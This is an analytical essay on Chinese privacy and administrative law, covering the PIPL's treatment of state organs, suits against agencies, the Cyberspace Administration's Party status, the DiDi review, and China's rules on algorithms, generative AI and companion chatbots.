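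The changes between the drafts mostly support Creemers. The legislature could have narrowed the exception that lets agencies withhold notice when it would impede their work, but instead extended it to requests for access. Article 50 is the best evidence for Horsley. It lets people sue over refused requests, and a legislature that wanted only to protect agencies could have omitted that right or exempted state organs from it.

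Horsley has since moved closer to the critics on one point, saying in her interview with the U.S.-China Perception Monitor that the law covers the government but is "primarily directed at" private companies. She also called it stricter than European law in some respects, because people must consent to the collection and use of their information. The consent claim is wrong for state organs, which do not need consent for what their statutory duties require.

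### Why an authoritarian government would want such a law

In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, asks why a government that watches its citizens so closely would protect their privacy. He finds three common explanations incomplete: economic growth, influence abroad and national security. The growth argument is that people shop online more when they trust companies with their data. But China's share of global online retail grew from under 1% to over 40% in roughly a decade, and privacy protection was weak for much of that time. Consumer trust also does not explain why the law covers state organs.

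Jia himself explains privacy law as a source of legitimacy for the central leadership. Scams, leaks and compulsory face scans had made people angry, and Party bodies had begun to describe invasions of privacy as a source of social instability. Privacy law let the leadership present itself as protecting the public from criminals, companies and careless local governments. He argues that this also softens criticism of the centre's own surveillance, so the law helps to maintain the surveillance state.

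Some of his evidence comes from official language. Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Party Congress mentions the protection of personal information once, next to food and drug safety, and not in its passages on digital development or trade. This is good evidence of how leaders want the public to see the law, but weaker evidence of what motivated its drafters.

Horsley gave a similar explanation in the interview. She said that the Party, though unelected, has to keep its legitimacy, and that privacy had quickly risen to the top of people's concerns. She and Jia differ mainly over the implications. She sees principles shared by China, the United States and Europe that they could use to build global rules, whereas Jia expects privacy laws in authoritarian states to have larger exempt areas and to keep legal activism under control. Under both accounts the law could restrain a local agency, but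 only Jia predicts that it will never be used against the central authorities.

### The COVID health codes

During the pandemic, phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red code based on their location, test results and other data. People needed a green code to travel or enter places such as malls and hospitals. In 2022, with the PIPL already in force, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 people to stop them from travelling to the city to protest over frozen bank deposits. It is hard to see how this was necessary for any statutory duty, as Article 34 requires. The authorities punished officials for it. The case shows that internal discipline can work when an abuse becomes a national scandal, and it fits Jia's account, in which local officials are the culprits.

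Horsley drew a more hopeful lesson from how the health codes ended. She said that once China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, people immediately pushed to end the health monitoring, and local governments that had planned to write the codes into permanent rules dropped those plans. Many foreign observers had expected the government to keep such a useful monitoring system.

She offers no evidence for the causal link, and the codes had also lost their main purpose when the restrictions ended. Even if she is right, people succeeded through public pressure, not through the law's remedies. Jia describes a smaller success of the same sort. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected to face scanning at the entrance to her residential community. After she wrote to the neighbourhood committee, the committee made the scans optional.

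### Lawsuits against agencies

In the best-known privacy lawsuit of these years, Guo Bing, another law professor, sued a private defendant, a safari park that required face scans for entry. He won compensation and the deletion of his biometric data. Agencies have also faced public interest lawsuits. Jia considers the rise of these suits an important development, but he calls them "controlled". Prosecutors, rather than the people whose data an agency has misused, decide which suits to bring.

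*The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits* (Zhang and Liu 2025) provides broader evidence on suing the government than was available when Horsley wrote. It analysed some 1.6 million documents from administrative lawsuits between 2014 and 2020. The number of new cases that courts accepted each year rose by 79%, to about 251,000, and the share of judgments in which the plaintiff won at least one claim rose from 33.2% to 42.2%. These figures suggest that Horsley's "seldom successful" is too pessimistic for suits against ordinary agencies. However, the win rate excludes suits against central and provincial authorities, as well as cases that courts closed with a ruling, usually on procedural grounds, so a plaintiff's chances at filing were probably lower.

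Plaintiffs did much worse in the areas that matter most for surveillance. They won 19.8% of public security cases in 2020, and 14.9% of those that challenged police detention, though both rates had risen since 2014. Plaintiffs won only one of 61 judgments in cases that mentioned freedom of speech, because the police had broken a procedural rule when they summoned someone. Courts never reviewed the Party's own actions, and Zhang and Liu report that local governments increasingly issue decisions jointly with the Party to avoid review.

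The data end before the PIPL took effect, so they cannot show how judges treat Article 50, but they do suggest which claims are most likely to succeed. In 2020, judges cited a breach of procedure in about three quarters of the cases that the government lost, and they had become less willing to examine whether the government had enough evidence for its action. A court may therefore be fairly comfortable ruling that an agency failed to notify someone or to give reasons for a refusal. Judges tend to avoid questions like whether the agency needed the person's data in the first place.

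Administrative reconsideration might suit that question better, because the reviewing body can consider whether an action was reasonable as well as whether it was legal. Luo (2025), in *Internalizing Public Disputes*, finds that the 2023 law made reconsideration the preferred channel for disputes with agencies, but that bureaucratic resistance still limits how much it can help people with grievances.

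### Data sharing and facial recognition since 2025

Two sets of rules from 2025 put some of the law's general language into practice. One of them, the State Council's Regulations on Government Data Sharing, took effect on 1 August and replaced a system that Horsley had described as based on policy with one based on binding regulation. Agencies must classify their data as open to unconditional sharing, conditional sharing or no sharing, and may use the data they receive only for the agreed purpose. Horsley expected this sort of legal structure, but it also gives agencies firmer authority to exchange personal files, which Article 36 of the draft would have made harder without consent.

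The Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications took effect on 1 June. The CAC, which people may not be able to sue, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security. Organisations may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work as well, which addresses complaints like those of Guo and Lao. As in Article 26 of the PIPL, cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with signs. Since public security is the job of the police, these conditions give people little ground to object to police cameras.

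## The Cyberspace Administration and its rules on algorithms and generative AI

The CAC writes most of China's rules on algorithms and generative AI and many of its data rules. In *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator*, which DigiChina published in August 2022, Horsley argues that the CAC makes rules, issues licences and imposes fines like a government agency, but that it belongs to the Communist Party and so may escape the law that holds agencies to account. She had raised this worry about merged party-state bodies in her 2019 essay, and the CAC is her most detailed example.

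### A Party office with a state name

The CAC began in the propaganda system as the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council's General Office created in May 2011 to coordinate the agencies that policed online content. It was part of the State Council Information Office, the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. Its first director ran all three offices and was also a vice director of the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

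In early 2014 the Party formed a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the internet office merged with the group's general office. That August the State Council authorised the "re-organized" office to manage online content and enforce the law in that area. The office kept its Chinese name but began calling itself the Cyberspace Administration of China in English.

In March 2018 the Party upgraded the leading group to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A State Council notice described the CAC and the commission's office as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed them among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. Horsley concluded that the CAC does not appear to be formally an administrative agency, even when it does the state work the State Council assigned it.

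The wording of later laws supports her. They refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", where one would expect "other State Council departments" if the CAC were one of them. When she wrote, the CAC's website listed its director's Party propaganda post first and his CAC post last. However, the State Council did formally appoint the CAC's leaders, though only after the Party had announced their Party posts.

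The CAC's powers have grown well beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, the Data Security Law of 2021 and the PIPL made it the coordinator for the fields they cover. Horsley found that its power to make rules on its own was clear only for online content and transfers of data abroad. She also noticed that the PIPL refers to "CAC provisions" where a Chinese law would normally refer to departmental rules, and asked what kind of legal text these provisions were. They may well be departmental rules, since the State Council's 2024 regulation on filing and review does not reserve such rules for the State Council's own agencies.

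### What the CAC does not publish

The CAC usually publishes draft rules for 30 days of comment, though sometimes for less. It also publishes some licensing procedures and lists of licence holders. But Horsley found no organisation chart, statement of its duties and staffing, budget, accounts, annual plan for rulemaking or annual report under the OGI Regulations. The CAC's website offered no way to request information, and its only channels for complaints were one for reporting breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for writing to the director.

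Party status does not fully explain why the CAC discloses less. The state secrets bureau is also a Party office with a state name, yet it publishes annual reports on open government, as does at least one local cyberspace office. After the 2018 restructuring, the State Council told the Central Propaganda Department that merged bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they independently perform statutory functions in their own names. The CAC's lower disclosure therefore seems to have been a choice.

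According to Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025), the CAC has since issued its first comprehensive annual report on the "rule of law" online, a 278-page document that includes plans for 2025. The report may partly make up for the missing rulemaking plan, but it is no substitute for accounts or for a duty to answer requests.

### Whether anyone can sue it

Horsley found no lawsuit against the national CAC and only a few against its local counterparts. Two of these cases suggest different answers to whether a local office can be sued. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's internet office was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. In 2020 a Shanghai court dismissed a claim against that city's internet office because the information requested was exempt from disclosure. The Shanghai office had answered the original request and apparently never argued that it was an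 improper defendant.

The Harbin ruling addresses the question more directly, since the Shanghai court apparently did not have to decide it. But the Harbin ruling came from a court of first instance, and Chinese courts are not bound by one another's rulings the way American courts are.

The Administrative Litigation Law may also allow suits against the CAC. It covers acts by administrative organs and by organisations that laws, regulations or rules authorise to exercise public powers, and three national laws now give the CAC such authority. A court could therefore hear a case against the CAC without deciding whether it belongs to the Party or the state. But judges may be reluctant to do so because Xi chairs the commission above the CAC.

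### The DiDi case

Horsley's main example is DiDi, the ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in a New York share sale, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review. The CAC cited possible data and national security risks without specifying them, stopped DiDi from registering new users, and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps.

The legal basis was doubtful, because under the rules then in force a company's purchase of network products or services could trigger a review, but a foreign share sale did not require Chinese approval. On 10 July the CAC proposed revised rules that would require reviews before certain foreign listings. It issued the draft alone, although the Cybersecurity Law calls for it to act with other regulators. Horsley noted that the CAC was following recent Party policy on cross-border data, and that DiDi may have angered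 the CAC by going ahead with the share sale after the CAC had asked for a delay.

The CAC's review of DiDi was supposed to take 45 days, or up to three and a half months in a contested case, but it took more than a year. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. An unnamed official listed many violations in a published interview but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the decision itself on national security grounds. It apparently finished reviewing two other companies without announcing it, and those companies simply said that they had fixed their problems.

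The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, after the review had begun, and the PIPL took effect later still. DiDi may have continued the same practices after those dates, or the CAC may have applied the laws to earlier conduct. Only the full decision, which is missing, would settle this. The official's list makes it likely that DiDi had real data problems, so Horsley's suggestion of a political motive is plausible but unproven.

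### The enforcement procedures

Two months after the fine, the CAC published draft procedures for imposing punishments. The draft was meant to replace the *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017), which covered only online content. Horsley translated the draft and reviewed it for DigiChina in November 2022.

Horsley found improvements, most of them taken from the Administrative Punishment Law, which the legislature had overhauled in 2021. Officials could not use illegally obtained evidence or fine someone twice for the same violation. More kinds of punishment would entitle the accused to a hearing, and a qualified lawyer would have to review major cases. Officials would normally have to reach a decision within 90 days.

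But Horsley thought the CAC seemed to have chosen carefully, because it left out six other protections in the same law. The table compares those six with the closest provisions in the draft she translated for DigiChina.

| Protection Horsley found missing | Nearest provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Investigators may not chair the hearing, and those who decide a fine may not collect it | Officials with a personal interest must withdraw (Art. 7) |
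| A limit of two years for punishing a violation, or five in some serious cases | A case must fall within "the statutory time period" (Art. 18) |
| Publication of who may punish, on what grounds, and how to seek a remedy | Each decision must explain how to appeal or sue (Art. 43) |
| A right to refuse inspection by officers who show no credentials | Officers should show their credentials (Art. 19) |
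| Publication of decisions with a certain social impact | A general principle of openness (Art. 3) |
| Compensation for harm caused by enforcement | None |

Some of these gaps are therefore narrower than her list suggests. For example, Article 18's reference to a statutory time period presumably brings in the two-year limit. The gaps on publication and compensation are the most serious.

The CAC adopted the final version on 3 February 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it took effect on 1 June. Summaries by the law firm WilmerHale, *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures*, and by China Justice Observer, *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023), mention none of the six protections. This is only weak evidence that the protections are still missing, because short summaries leave things out.

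WilmerHale's summary shows some other changes from the draft, which let the leaders of a cyberspace office extend their own deadline repeatedly in a very complex case. In the final version, a higher office or the CAC must decide on any extension beyond the first 60 days, which gives a company under investigation by a local office some protection against endless delay. The final version also requires city and lower-level offices to report cases involving national security to the office above them.

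Under both versions, people may seek reconsideration of a punishment or sue over it. Horsley doubted that this settled anything, since the CAC was promising remedies that might not legally apply to it. In her reading, the Administrative Punishment Law did not technically bind the CAC where the agency chose not to adopt the law's requirements.

Local offices sometimes act more like ordinary agencies. Yinchuan's internet information office has published a list of its powers to punish, with the legal basis for each and the steps its officials must follow. Horsley noted that the CAC leaves most punishments to local offices, so a typical company may face a more open regulator than DiDi did.

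Horsley and Rogier Creemers also wrote a chapter on the CAC for *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, which Creemers edited with Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight.

### The algorithm and generative AI rules

Horsley does not appear to have published an article on China's AI rules. Her 2024 CV lists none, and she was not among the specialists DigiChina asked to comment on the two main drafts.

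The first of these drafts, in August 2021, dealt with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in apps and online shops. According to DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), the draft required companies to promote "mainstream" values, avoid addicting users, and stop charging some customers more on the basis of their data. It also covered the algorithms that assign work to delivery drivers. The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022 (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024).

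Users would get a right to an explanation of algorithms that seriously affected them, and could edit the tags a service used to describe them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University doubted that this would give them much control. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also relies on what people watch and for how long, which would be hard to show users in a useful form.

The draft also introduced algorithm filing, which required services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with the CAC or a provincial office. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023 and used the same filing system.

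On 11 April 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI. The draft made companies responsible for what their systems produced and set strict standards for training data. Before offering a service to the public, a company would have to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling explained in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* that a filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The final measures appeared in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

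### Horsley's questions and the generative AI measures

Horsley has not applied her usual questions about authority, consultation and remedies to the generative AI measures, so the answers here are not her views.

The measures cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and a law on scientific and technological progress, none of which mentioned generative AI at the time. The provisions on content fit the CAC's original mandate well. The CAC's authority over the quality of training data, or the intellectual property in that data, is less obvious, and the involvement of other agencies probably helped there.

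The CAC published the draft measures alone but issued the final version with six State Council bodies, including the main planning agency and the ministries responsible for industry, science and the police. This also affects remedies, because if the police punish a company under the measures, the company can sue the police without having to show that the CAC can be sued.

The comment period ran from 11 April to 10 May, which is 30 days counting both the first and last. This barely met the normal standard for departmental rules, even though the draft raised new technical problems.

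The text changed a good deal between the draft and the final measures. The draft applied to research and development, which Toner found odd because most of its articles concerned companies that offered services. The final measures exclude research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", and Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns rather than what is true. The final text calls for companies to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. It also drops a requirement to retrain models within three months to stop them repeating prohibited output.

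These changes match what outside critics had asked for. But the ministries that joined between the draft and the final text had their own reasons to want lighter rules, and it is unclear from the public record how much influence they had and how much the comments had. Feedback to commenters, which Horsley has long wanted, would have helped clarify this.

The measures do not require the CAC to publish its decisions on assessments or filings. It does publish lists of services that have completed the process, but a rejected company cannot learn from these lists what standard it failed to meet.

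The measures are weakest on appeals. Users may complain to the authorities about a service, but a company has no specific way under the measures to contest a failed assessment or a refused filing. The enforcement procedures may not help, because they deal with punishments. The Administrative Licensing Law might not apply either, because a filing is formally a registration and not a licence, even though a company cannot launch without it. A company in this position might have less protection than one the CAC has fined.

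### Other readings of the AI rules

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace focuses more on how the rules work than on who can challenge them. In the 2023 DigiChina forum, he noted that the generative AI draft covered almost the same uses as the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect only a few months earlier. Regulators who write a separate rule for each application have to keep writing new ones. But the CAC could move quickly because it could reuse tools such as algorithm filing, and Sheehan thought other governments could learn from this.

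His account makes Horsley's concerns more pressing. If the CAC builds each new rule on the same filing system, any failure to publish reasons or provide a clear way to appeal in that system affects every rule that uses it.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that Chinese regulators are more lenient towards AI companies than European and American regulators are. She warns that this could leave regulation lagging behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. She thanks Horsley for comments on an earlier draft, though Horsley may not agree with her.

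The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *China TMT* that authorities significantly intensified enforcement for AI and online platforms in November and December 2025. More cases do not necessarily mean harsher penalties, so Zhang could still be right. If the CAC published full decisions, outsiders could judge this more easily by comparing what companies did with the penalties they received.

In the 2021 forum, Creemers pointed out that the algorithm rules cover online services but not the government's own use of algorithms. He thought this fitted a wider trend in which Chinese law strengthens people's rights as consumers and employees but avoids giving them strong rights against the state. The PIPL does apply to automated decisions by state organs. But unlike a video app, a city that used an algorithm to decide who received welfare would not have to file it.

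He also noted that the draft's maximum fine for ordinary violations was only 30,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. The final algorithm rules raised it to 100,000 yuan, which is still trivial. The CAC's main power over these companies is that it can suspend a service or keep it off the market, and these are the decisions a company most needs a way to appeal.

### AI in the law since 2025

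In September 2022 the CAC proposed heavier penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, which Horsley discussed in her November article. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. They include a new provision on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives AI regulation a basis in national law that it lacked in 2023. But the provision is a statement of policy and does not define the CAC's powers over AI or create a right to challenge them.

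A general AI law has taken longer than many expected. Sheehan (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July, predicted that China would keep issuing targeted rules while preparing a "capstone" national law. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025.

Further targeted rules, requiring labels on AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions, which the University of Cologne describes as the world's first national rules dedicated to such services. The measures treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. A user who forms a relationship with a chatbot has very different interests from a company that wants to sell one. Restricting or closing such a service affects both, but neither has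 a clearly established way to take the CAC to court.
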